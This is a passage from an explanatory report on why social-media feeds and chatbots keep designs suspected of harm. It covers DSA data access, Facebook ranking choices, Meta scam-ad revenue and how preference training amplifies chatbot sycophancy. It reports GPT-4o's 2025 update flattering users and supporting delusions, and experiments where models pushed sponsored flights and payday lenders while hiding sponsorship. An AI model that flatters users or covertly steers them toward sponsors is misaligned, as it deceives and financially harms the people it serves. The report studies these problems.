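The right was still limited in practice in 2026. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports a talk in which the social scientist Katrin Weller called Article 40 helpful but not a perfect solution. One problem is that the law never defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, found that platforms interpret the word narrowly, as anonymised totals in datasets they have already prepared. To learn what a depressed 15-year-old saw on TikTok, a researcher needs the sequence of videos, and a table of average viewing by age group would be little use.

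Enforcement has also been slow. The duty has applied to the first group of large platforms since 2023, but the Commission didn't accept X's plan for giving researchers access until July 2026. X then had six months to carry out the plan, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). Because the law concerns risks in the EU, it does little to help someone studying American teenagers.

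Large platforms must also publish yearly risk assessments and outside audits. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found these documents so long and legalistic that they built an AI tool to search them. The companies write the risk assessments themselves, so outsiders mainly learn which risks a company admits to and whether its auditor was satisfied.

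### Should regulators act on less evidence?

Research would still lag behind the products even if every platform complied with Article 40. Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias, a Cornell researcher who studies technology and society, call the result a "failing cycle". Orben and Matias (2025), in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, set out the problem and possible remedies, which University of Cambridge summarises. The cycle has four steps:

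1. Companies release products to millions of people without enough safety research, so the work falls to independent scientists.
2. Those scientists lack money and data and can't produce strong causal evidence in time.
3. Governments find it harder to regulate without that evidence.
4. Companies face little pressure, so they have little reason to pay for safety research on the next product.

Orben and Matias want to break the cycle with "minimum viable evidence", a lower standard of proof for starting to test remedies. Members of the public, affected communities or quick-working expert panels would set the standard. Researchers would then test safer designs while still studying how much harm the existing design does.

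If a company obstructed research or kept its own safety tests secret, the standard would fall further. Companies currently benefit when evidence is missing, and this rule would put them at a disadvantage for withholding it. But it would be difficult to decide what counts as obstruction. Meta, for example, would presumably say it ended Project Mercury because the method had failed.

Orben and Matias also propose public registries where people could report harms. Consumer Reports describes a related "Bad if true" list, which would rank possible harms for investigation before anyone had confirmed them. Registries could reveal problems that surveys miss, but they would be poor at measuring how common a problem is. For example, after a widely reported suicide involving a chatbot, people would probably send in more reports even if such cases had not become more common.

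The main objection to a lower standard is that it creates more false alarms. Suppose, hypothetically, that regulators suspect 100 designs, of which 20 are harmful. A strict standard might catch 8 of the harmful designs and wrongly flag 2 harmless ones. A looser one might catch 16 but wrongly flag 24, so 60% of its warnings would be mistaken.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what a warning leads to. The 24 mistakes do little harm if the result is a trial of fewer notifications, but if it is a ban, people lose 24 harmless designs, some of which they may value. Przybylski and a co-author warn that policies made without better data may rest on misleading information, and that overly restrictive rules could reduce the benefits of digital platforms, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Translating Scientific Evidence into Effective Policies for Health and Technology*. They also accept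 that inaction may let harm continue.

Orben and Matias ask for tests rather than bans, which answers much of this objection. But a government under pressure might use the weaker evidence to justify stronger action. Their proposal makes most sense for changes that are cheap and easy to reverse.

### Who can see a chatbot conversation?

Chatbot conversations are private, so researchers usually rely on users to donate them, ideally after software has removed names and other identifying details. A donated log contains both sides of the conversation, word for word. That is better than the data researchers used to get from most social media platforms' APIs, which covered what people posted or shared but very little of what they saw.

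People who donate their chats are unlikely to be typical, however. Someone who has told a chatbot about an affair or a suicide plan may be the least willing to hand over the log. Chats also contain the secrets of other people, such as friends or former partners, who have not agreed to share them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that researchers could analyse sensitive data in secure facilities without taking copies away, as they already do with American census records.

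Outsiders depend on companies to publish overall figures. OpenAI estimated how many users show signs of suicidal planning by running software on logs that only it holds, so no outsider could repeat the calculation. The company also chose the categories. When it reported that an update had improved ChatGPT's replies, readers couldn't tell how many earlier updates had failed. Facebook's paper on hate speech has the same weakness. Still, OpenAI did the opposite of what the Meta analyst recommended and released figures that its critics were bound to use against it.

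Laws on AI require some disclosure, but little of it concerns how people use chatbots. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The law covers catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so it would not cover a chatbot that made many users slightly lonelier.

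The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Makers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents to regulators. Belli objects that both laws rely mainly on the companies' own assessments. The developer chooses the test, decides what counts as harmful behaviour and publishes the result, and no one else has to confirm it. Neither law gives researchers a right to usage data comparable to the one in Article 40 of the Digital Services Act.

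ChatGPT now falls partly under Article 40. The Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, reported that OpenAI had until the end of November to comply. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say that the duties on audits, risk assessment and data access apply to ChatGPT's search function. It has 159.1 million users in the EU, but search is only part of what people use ChatGPT for.

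Supervision limited to search may leave out the conversations that researchers most need to see. A question about polling dates will often trigger a search, but a teenager who talks to ChatGPT about feeling worthless may never trigger one. It was not yet clear in late 2026 how far the Commission would extend its supervision beyond search.

### Where outsiders know more, and where they know less

| What outsiders want to know | Feeds | Chatbots |
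|---|---|---|
| How the product responds to a particular input | Hard to test, because ranking depends on the user's history and other people's posts | Easier, because anyone can send a message and read the reply |
| What one person saw | Often incomplete, even with the person's help | Usually complete, if the person donates the log |
| What millions of people see | Partly visible from public posts and, in the EU, Article 40 requests | Known mainly from companies' own reports |
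| What the company has learned about harm | Partly known from leaks and lawsuits | Known mainly from what the company publishes |

Outsiders can more easily show that a chatbot can behave badly than how often it does. A company can respond to a disturbing transcript by saying such cases are rare, and only the company has the data to check that claim.

Ian Russell had his daughter's phone and still waited years for the platforms' records. A parent with access to a child's ChatGPT account could read the saved conversations the same day. But that parent would be no better able than Russell was to find out how many other children had received similar messages.

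## Why did platforms keep designs that they had reason to think harmful?

Facebook's staff often knew about problems with its feed years before outsiders did. They wrote memos, ran tests and proposed fixes, but executives accepted only some of the fixes. A lack of evidence therefore can't fully explain why these designs lasted. Leaked documents suggest that executives also kept them because they did not want to reduce use of Facebook or anger politicians.

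### From advertisements to angry posts

Platforms sell their users' attention to advertisers. Advertising brought in nearly all of Facebook's $86 billion revenue in 2020, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article that drew on documents leaked by Frances Haugen. The company earns more when people visit more often and see more advertisements each time. Its software predicts comments, shares and other reactions, which managers treat as signs of a healthy business. Publishers and politicians notice which posts get those reactions and make more posts like them.

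Suppose a platform shows each of its million daily users 15 advertisements a day and earns one cent per advertisement, or $150,000 a day in total. A calmer feed that cut the number of advertisements seen by 3% would cost it $4,500 a day, or about $1.6 million a year. A short experiment can detect that loss, but not whether the calmer feed made an election less bitter, which would earn the platform nothing.

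But the need to keep people coming back sometimes favours a better feed, even if a worse one would show them more advertisements in the short term. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) reports that when a Facebook researcher turned off the ranking for some users, they scrolled for longer in search of something interesting and saw more advertisements, so revenue rose. These users also hid 50% more posts. Facebook kept its ranking, presumably because people who dislike their feed eventually stop opening it.

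### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour interactions between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that watching videos passively was worse for people's well-being, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Staff discussed another motive internally. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

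Facebook measured "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, with a points system. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to how close the two people were. KEYT reported that the company had surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, so the weights had some basis in what users said. However, respondents cared more about who they interacted with than about the type of interaction.

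The system scored arguments as highly as friendly conversations. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook about the success of his company's post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. If each of those earned 30 points, the post scored as much as one with 870,000 likes. BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change, so it had an interest in complaining, but Facebook's data scientists cited Peretti's email in a memo warning of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

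Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties said they tried not to attack their opponents harshly, but used what worked. Politicians have a reason to blame Facebook for their own conduct, but they were describing a change in what people post, which the feed experiments could not detect.

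The 2018 change mostly worked as a business decision. People spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Many users said in surveys that their feeds had become worse.

Staff then proposed fixes. One was to reduce a boost for posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Tests showed that this cut the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook made the change for civic and health posts. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other subjects. He was open to testing it, she wrote afterwards, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced MSI, its measure of "meaningful social interactions", in the name of well-being, and protecting it was now a reason to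 refuse a fix.

Facebook could sometimes reduce harm without making users less active. Its data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts which drew angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, according to Nieman Lab (2021). When Facebook finally stopped counting angry reactions in ranking posts, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before. An actual loss of revenue therefore cannot explain the delay, though Facebook may have feared one.

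*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes another experiment, in which engineers trained software to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and showed those posts less prominently. The change worked, but this time people opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker version that left more of the objectionable posts in the feed and did not reduce use, and Facebook adopted it. A spokesman said that the company never changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

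Andy Stone, another spokesman, said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames Facebook for polarisation as a whole. But the staff made the narrower complaint that they had found a way to reduce false and divisive posts, and that Zuckerberg would not use it widely if it made people interact less.

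### Were users getting what they wanted?

Platforms could argue that people react to what they want to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this by asking Twitter users what they wanted to see.

In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the ten that Twitter's ranking would have shown first, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from. They described the emotions in each tweet and how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see others like it.

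| Outcome | Ranked tweets compared with newest-first tweets, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Overall, users said they wanted the tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking slightly more than those in an unranked feed, but they wanted the political tweets it chose less. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. For politics at least, time spent was a poor guide to what people said they wanted.

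The gap is modest, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The study also measured readers' immediate feelings about the other side, which may not have lasted. But both sets drew on the same person's account, so the result is hard to explain by angry people following angry accounts.

Ranking by stated preference would have solved only part of the problem. When Milli and colleagues reordered each person's roughly 20 tweets by how much the person wanted them, the top ten were less angry and less partisan. But most of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other political side, including those that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced these attacks without showing people more from their own side.

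### Emergency changes and fact-checkers

After the November 2020 election, Facebook gave more weight to its scores for the quality of news publishers, as one of its temporary break-glass measures. Mainstream publishers such as CNN became more visible and hyperpartisan pages less so. Roose and colleagues report that employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, said there had never been a plan to make the changes permanent.

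Facebook rolled back as many as 22 emergency measures at some point after the election, according to an internal spreadsheet reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). On 6 January 2021, as a mob attacked the US Capitol, staff hurried to restore many of them.

Some staff had wanted to keep a measure that slowed the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach people with no connection to the original poster. In 2019, a Facebook data scientist estimated that such limits would cut political misinformation in links by 25% and halve the number of photos containing it, according to Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021). Stone replied that Facebook used the limits sparingly because they also suppressed harmless posts.

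That objection has some force, and keeping the measures might not have prevented the attack. Facebook had limited members of groups to 100 invitations a day, then 30, and groups claiming that Joe Biden had stolen the election still grew quickly. Rosen (2021), in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, said that the company had left many measures in place until Biden took office, and called it absurd to blame the violence on how Facebook had handled the measures. In late 2019, Facebook had also begun to phase out the models that boosted political posts based on how likely people were to reshare them. So it did make some permanent changes, but mostly for politics, where it was under the most scrutiny.

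Fear of a political backlash also discouraged changes. Roose and colleagues reported that policy executives vetoed a tool that told people when they had interacted with false news, because it would mostly have notified people who shared stories from right-wing sites. Rosen disputed this, saying the tool had worked less well than hoped.

Political pressure probably mattered more than advertising when Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its American fact-checking programme. Donald Trump, who was about to return to office, was asked whether Zuckerberg was responding to his past threats, and answered "Probably", according to OPB's *Meta says it will end fact checking* (2025). Zuckerberg complained of censorship, but PolitiFact, one of the programme's partners, pointed out that fact-checkers had never had the power to remove posts and that Meta had exempted politicians from checking.

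Little is known about how well the replacement, Community Notes, works on Meta's apps. Ten months later, the company still described it as at an early stage, with limited American data, according to the Oversight Board's *Board to Review Meta’s Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2025). In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026), the board concluded that user-written notes could improve debate if there were enough of them, they appeared quickly enough, and they were hard to manipulate. Mantzarlis found that notes covered only 3% of one list of false Instagram posts, which suggests that there are still too few.

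Meta also stopped suppressing news in 2025. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that reactions to news rose afterward, especially reactions to low-quality sources. Because Meta had changed its ranking, the rise is poor evidence about the effect of losing fact-checkers.

### Scam advertisements

Scam advertising is a clearer test than feed design of whether a company will give up revenue to prevent harm. Nobody disputes that fraud harms its victims, while researchers disagree about whether a feed makes people more hostile.

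In November 2025, Reuters' *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune* reported that Meta had projected earning about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta's software estimated how likely each advertiser was to be a fraudster, but the company banned only those with an estimated likelihood of at least 95%. It charged other suspected fraudsters more to advertise. The higher prices discouraged some of them and made up part of the revenue that Meta lost.

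Managers also limited how much revenue Meta could lose through enforcement. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million. Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements that carried the most legal risk. The team could therefore remove less than 4% of that revenue before reaching its limit, which also included revenue lost when harmless advertisements were blocked by mistake.

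Stone said the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said the 0.15% was not a hard limit, and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams and other banned advertising to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027, a pace that protected its revenue forecasts.

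### When is a penalty large enough?

Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam advertisements. Staff concluded that the $3.5 billion in revenue was almost certainly more than a settlement would cost. According to the same document, executives decided to act only when regulators were about to, though Stone denied that this was company policy.

The general rule for a company that cares only about money is to keep a design if

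*G* > *q* × *F* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*d*

where *G* is the present value of what the design earns, *q* is the chance of a penalty, *F* is its size, *r* is the yearly discount rate and *d* is the number of years before the penalty arrives. Delay helps the company because it can invest the money in the meantime.

In 2026, Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion over ten years to settle states' claims concerning teenagers, although $5.3 billion of that depends on what YouTube and TikTok do, according to Meta (2026). Its revenue in 2025 was $201 billion (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The full settlement is 9% of that year's revenue, and a yearly instalment of $1.8 billion is just over three days' worth.

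Suppose that in 2018 executives had given this settlement a 50% chance of happening and discounted future money at 8% a year.

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Ten yearly payments of $1.8 billion | $18 billion |
| Value of those payments in 2026 | $12.1 billion |
| Value in 2018, eight years earlier | $6.5 billion |
| After allowing for a 50% chance | $3.3 billion |

The disputed designs would have paid for themselves if they had earned an extra $570 million a year for those eight years, about 0.7% of the company's 2020 revenue.

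This calculation makes the penalty look small partly because it compares the payment with revenue rather than profit. It also favors the critics by using the whole company's revenue, although the case was about teenagers. If teenagers brought in 2% of Meta's revenue (another invented figure), that would be about $4 billion a year, and a yearly payment of $1.8 billion would take nearly half of it. But teenagers who form a habit may stay for decades as adults, so they may be worth more to Meta than their current revenue suggests.

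The sum also leaves out other lawsuits, any use lost to the new limits on teenagers, and the small chance of a much larger penalty. Meta said in a court filing that the penalties in the states' case could in theory reach $1.4 trillion, which legal experts considered unlikely or impossible. Executives may also care about staff morale or about the children. But the harm to those children enters the formula only if a court or regulator makes the company count it, or if the company chooses to out of conscience.

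### What happens if one company acts alone?

A company that makes its feed less absorbing may lose users to a rival that doesn't. When researchers switched off ranking for some Facebook and Instagram users in 2020, those users spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and Reddit instead, according to *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* from Stanford Graduate School of Business.

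The table gives invented yearly profits for one company, depending on what it and its rival do.

| | Rival keeps its design | Rival changes too |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its design | 100 | 110 |
| Company changes its design | 85 | 97 |

The company earns more by keeping its design, whatever its rival does. Changing alone costs it 15, but each company would lose only 3 if a law made both change. A company might therefore accept a law requiring everyone to make a change that it would never make alone.

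Meta made this argument when it settled, saying that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. It agreed to stricter time limits if TikTok and YouTube joined. Meta also gains if its rivals face the same restrictions. But competition doesn't excuse every design. Giving the angry reaction less weight didn't reduce activity on Facebook. An internal Meta review also found that scams were easier to advertise on its platforms than on Google, so at least one large competitor was managing with stricter checks.

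### Would different ranking have made much difference?

The companies' choices may have mattered less than their critics think. If users prefer to follow people who agree with them and to share what makes them angry, a platform could become divided no matter how it ranks posts.

*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulated a platform with 500 users. A language model played each user, whose age, party, interests and other traits were based on an American election survey. Over 10,000 steps, the users wrote posts about news stories, reposted other users' posts and chose whom to follow.

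The users quickly divided by party. Judging by the study's measure of segregation, about 92% of links between users with a party affiliation connected members of the same party. The most-followed 10% of users had at least three-quarters of all followers. Users who were more partisan were slightly more popular.

The researchers then tried six changes, in more extreme forms than a real platform would probably adopt. A chronological feed cut the most popular user's following from 203 to 56 but strengthened the link between partisanship and popularity. Favouring posts that showed empathy and reasoning weakened that link, yet about 87% of connections between users were still within parties. Showing people more posts from the other side had almost no effect. Larooij and Törnberg concluded that the problems may come from the way reposts build networks, and that adjusting the algorithm won't be enough.

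Larooij and Törnberg describe their basic platform as having no recommendation algorithm, but that isn't quite right, because half of every user's feed was popular posts from strangers, chosen by how often others had reposted them. The simulation therefore shows that simple ranking can produce these problems, but not that they would arise without any ranking. It may also exaggerate partisanship, because the language model chooses whom to follow from a short biography and may reproduce a stereotype. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge such biases and call their findings a starting point. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) uses simulated users more cautiously, to choose which ideas are worth testing on people.

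Evidence from real users counts against the strong form of this explanation. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking showed people more anger than they got from the accounts they had chosen, and Facebook's own tests found that small changes to its ranking formula reduced misinformation. User demand and networks probably limit how much any ranking could achieve, but they don't explain why Facebook turned down available improvements.

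The effect of a change also depends on its details. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm and simulated the spread of election posts. Changing the algorithm's weights did little to reduce the advantage of unreliable sources, and sometimes increased it. They got better results by fully promoting a post only if the algorithm predicted enough replies and quotations, which take more thought than likes. This reduced the exposure of unreliable posts without reducing overall engagement.

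Li and Gao's rule treats a reply as a sign of thought. Facebook made a similar assumption in 2018 when it gave a comment 30 points, but the 16,000 comments on BuzzFeed's post were largely an argument. The rule might reduce misinformation and still reward anger, so a platform would need to test it on real users and measure both effects.

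## Do chatbot companies face the same incentives?

Chatbot companies also have reason to give people what they like instead of what helps them. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users so much that the company had to withdraw it. But unlike with feeds, every chatbot reply takes costly computing, so a user who chats for an extra hour can lose the company money. A chatbot company's incentive to keep people talking therefore depends on how it earns its revenue.

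### How a chatbot learns to flatter

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further to give good answers. In the stage called reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the score combines several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Engineers decide how much each signal counts, much as Facebook's engineers set the weights on comments and shares.

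To find out what people like, developers often show them two answers and ask which is better. Software then learns to give each answer a score *r* that fits those choices:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan, and 55% of raters prefer an answer that praises the plan to one that points out its main flaw. The flattering answer then scores higher by ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or 0.20.

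Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. In a common form of this training, the odds of giving the flattering answer over the other grow by a factor of *e*^(0.20 ÷ β), where β is a setting that limits how far the model can move from its starting point. If the model was equally likely to give either answer at first and β is 0.05, the odds become about 55 to 1, and it flatters 98% of the time. Real training rarely gets that far, and other signals discourage flattery, but the model can still end up flattering much more than 55% of the time.

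Raters also judge an answer before they know the results of following it. The owner of the weak business plan may click the thumbs-up today and lose her savings next year, but the training data will contain only the thumbs-up. Flattery may even make people more confident in their ratings. Ifländer and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic chatbots left people more certain that they were right in a conflict and less willing to resolve it.

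### The April 2025 update

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI prepared a sixth major update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. Another change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An example with invented scores shows how this can favor flattery without anyone intending it. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while the thumbs ratings give them 0.3 and 0.6. If the ratings count half as much as the main signal, the frank answer scores higher, 1.15 to 1.10. If the two count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.4 to 1.3.

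The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. It generally did well on automated tests of maths, coding and conversation. The company's safety tests focused on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide, and none of its launch tests tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem.

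OpenAI had to choose between the favourable numbers and the testers' unease, and it launched. It later called this "the wrong call".

- **24–25 April.** OpenAI released the update to all ChatGPT users. There were about 500 million a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.
- **27 April.** After two days of monitoring, the company concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation.
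- **28 April.** It began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
- **2 May.** It published its account of what had gone wrong.

By then users had posted many examples. VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT had praised almost any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but it had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of the launch process.

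OpenAI's decision to launch resembles Facebook's decisions about its feed, since both companies gave good user metrics more weight than the doubts of staff. But OpenAI reversed its decision within four days, whereas Facebook took years to stop counting angry reactions. OpenAI could easily go back because it had a popular earlier version ready, and the fault was obvious to anyone who asked ChatGPT about a bad idea. OpenAI would probably have kept a model that flattered people only slightly more than its predecessor.

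OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to block a release if the model behaved badly, even if users liked it. It also promised to announce smaller updates and their known limitations. These commitments address the specific failure well. However, the account is OpenAI's own, and OpenAI published no figure in it for how much more sycophantic the update was, so outsiders can't compare the update with later models.

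### Do newer models flatter less?

Researchers can measure one kind of sycophancy by asking a model factual questions twice, once neutrally and once with the user's mistaken opinion attached. If the model answers 90% correctly without the opinion and 70% with it, the opinion lowered its accuracy by 20 percentage points. Anyone can repeat this test on each new model. But it doesn't measure the flattery that most embarrassed OpenAI, because questions like whether someone should leave her husband or quit her job have no agreed correct answer.

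Studies of real conversations come closer to measuring this kind of flattery. Ifländer and colleagues report that the analysis of harmed users' chats, which found a 70% rate of sycophancy, covered over 391,000 conversations. The analysis also found that chatbots were significantly more likely to escalate romantic talk once a user had started it. But it can't show whether models have improved since.

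This evidence shows at most that OpenAI withdrew one unusually sycophantic model. The cause of sycophancy will remain as long as developers train models on what users like. It doesn't depend on advertising, since a company that sold only subscriptions would have the same reason to want users to rate each answer highly.

### When does longer use pay?

A feed mostly selects posts that already exist, so another half-hour of scrolling costs the platform little. A chatbot has to compute every reply. The effect of an extra hour of chatting on profit is roughly

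*a* + *s* − *c*

where *a* is what the company earns from advertisements in that hour, *s* is any increase in future subscriptions or purchases, and *c* is the cost of computing. For a feed, *c* is small, so more use nearly always pays. For a chatbot, the answer depends on the source of revenue.

| Revenue source | Immediate effect of an extra hour | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flat monthly subscription | Lowers profit, because the fee stays the same | May raise it, if a habit makes people renew |
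| Business contract | Raises profit if the customer pays by volume, lowers it under a flat fee | May lower it, if the customer finds that the extra use was wasted |
| Advertising | Raises profit only if advertisements earn more than the computing costs | May raise it, if people return more often |
| Companion app | Depends on its mix of subscriptions, advertisements and purchases | May raise it, if people become attached |

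Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented or famous characters, is the only chatbot company whose detailed finances are public. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in October 2026, and its chief executive had to describe its finances to the court under oath. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company earned about $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

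Character.AI spent more on computing alone than it earned. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) puts the computing bill for January to August at $56.1 million, or about $7 million a month. Advertising therefore brought in about 36 cents for every dollar spent on computing. If ad revenue and computing costs both rose in proportion to chat time, each extra hour of chatting lost money unless it also led someone to subscribe or buy something.

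Some of the computing bill presumably went to training models, a cost that doesn't rise when people chat for longer. But even if training made up half the bill, advertising would have covered only 71% of the rest.

This may not last. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing the news site 404 Media, Character.AI's monthly computing costs fell from $13.8 million in 2024 to $10 million in 2025. The company saved money partly by using cheaper chips and adapting models that other companies had released for anyone to use.

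| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, per month | $13.8 million | $10 million | $7 million (January to August) |
| Advertising, per month | None | $0.5 million (July) | $2.5 million (August) |

If computing costs fell to $3 million a month and advertising revenue rose to $4 million, advertising would start to cover the cost of longer conversations, and the company would have much the same reason as Facebook to prolong them. Part of the fall in computing costs may reflect less use, since Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in late 2025. But a company that loses money on long conversations today could profit from them within a few years without changing its product.

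### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) says that within six weeks they were reportedly earning money at a rate of about $100 million a year, far less than Facebook's $86 billion in 2020. That is about 12 cents a year for each of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in late 2025, although the test presumably reached only some of them. Google had already added advertisements to the AI-written summaries in its search results in May 2025.

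When OpenAI announced the test, it said that advertisements would be labeled, appear separately from ChatGPT's answers and have no influence on them. This is a meaningful limit because the obvious danger of advertising in a chatbot, unlike in a feed, is that it could change the answers. Someone who asks for a flight to Mumbai is valuable to an airline whether she chats for two minutes or two hours, so OpenAI can earn more by changing its recommendation than by keeping her talking.

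Experiments suggest that models would do this if a company told them to. Wu and colleagues tested 23 models in 2026, and Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on two older OpenAI models and ten models that anyone can download. Both groups told each model that it was the booking assistant for a travel site with three sponsoring airlines. The user wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model could recommend a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one with a similar schedule at $500 to $700.

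The ten downloadable models recommended the expensive flight in 47% of trials on average, with individual models ranging from 17% to 81%. The OpenAI models did so in 53%. In a second experiment, the user had already chosen the cheaper flight, but the downloadable models mentioned the sponsored one in 42% of trials. They didn't clearly disclose the sponsorship in 72% of those cases.

The worst results came when the researchers told the models to promote payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest, and then described a user in financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the other models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted any reply that named a lender as promotion, including the occasional warning against one. They checked a sample of replies and estimated that this inflated the figures by less than 2%.

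These experiments show what models do when instructed to favour a sponsor, and OpenAI says it does not give ChatGPT such instructions. The OpenAI models tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, were old by 2026, and newer ones may refuse more often. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, compared with about 71% in the original experiments, and Maier and colleagues think later safety training is the simplest explanation.

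The figures are also sensitive to small technical choices. The researchers first measured a sponsored rate of 4.7%, when they had expected about 65%. The model judging the replies had run out of space before giving its verdict, and the software had recorded those cases as unclear. An auditor could make the same mistake and wrongly conclude that a chatbot's recommendations are honest.

Users can easily protect themselves by asking for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation. This reduced the rate of sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% for the downloadable models and to zero for OpenAI's. But users have to suspect a problem first. A feed labels sponsored posts, whereas a traveller can't see the instructions behind a chatbot's recommendation.

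### Companion apps

Among chatbots, companion apps most closely match the engagement-based design of social media, because the product is companionship. Someone who talks to a companion in the evening may want the conversation to continue, unlike a person who only wants ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet. The firm may also want it to continue if it sells advertisements, extra features or subscriptions for access to the companion.

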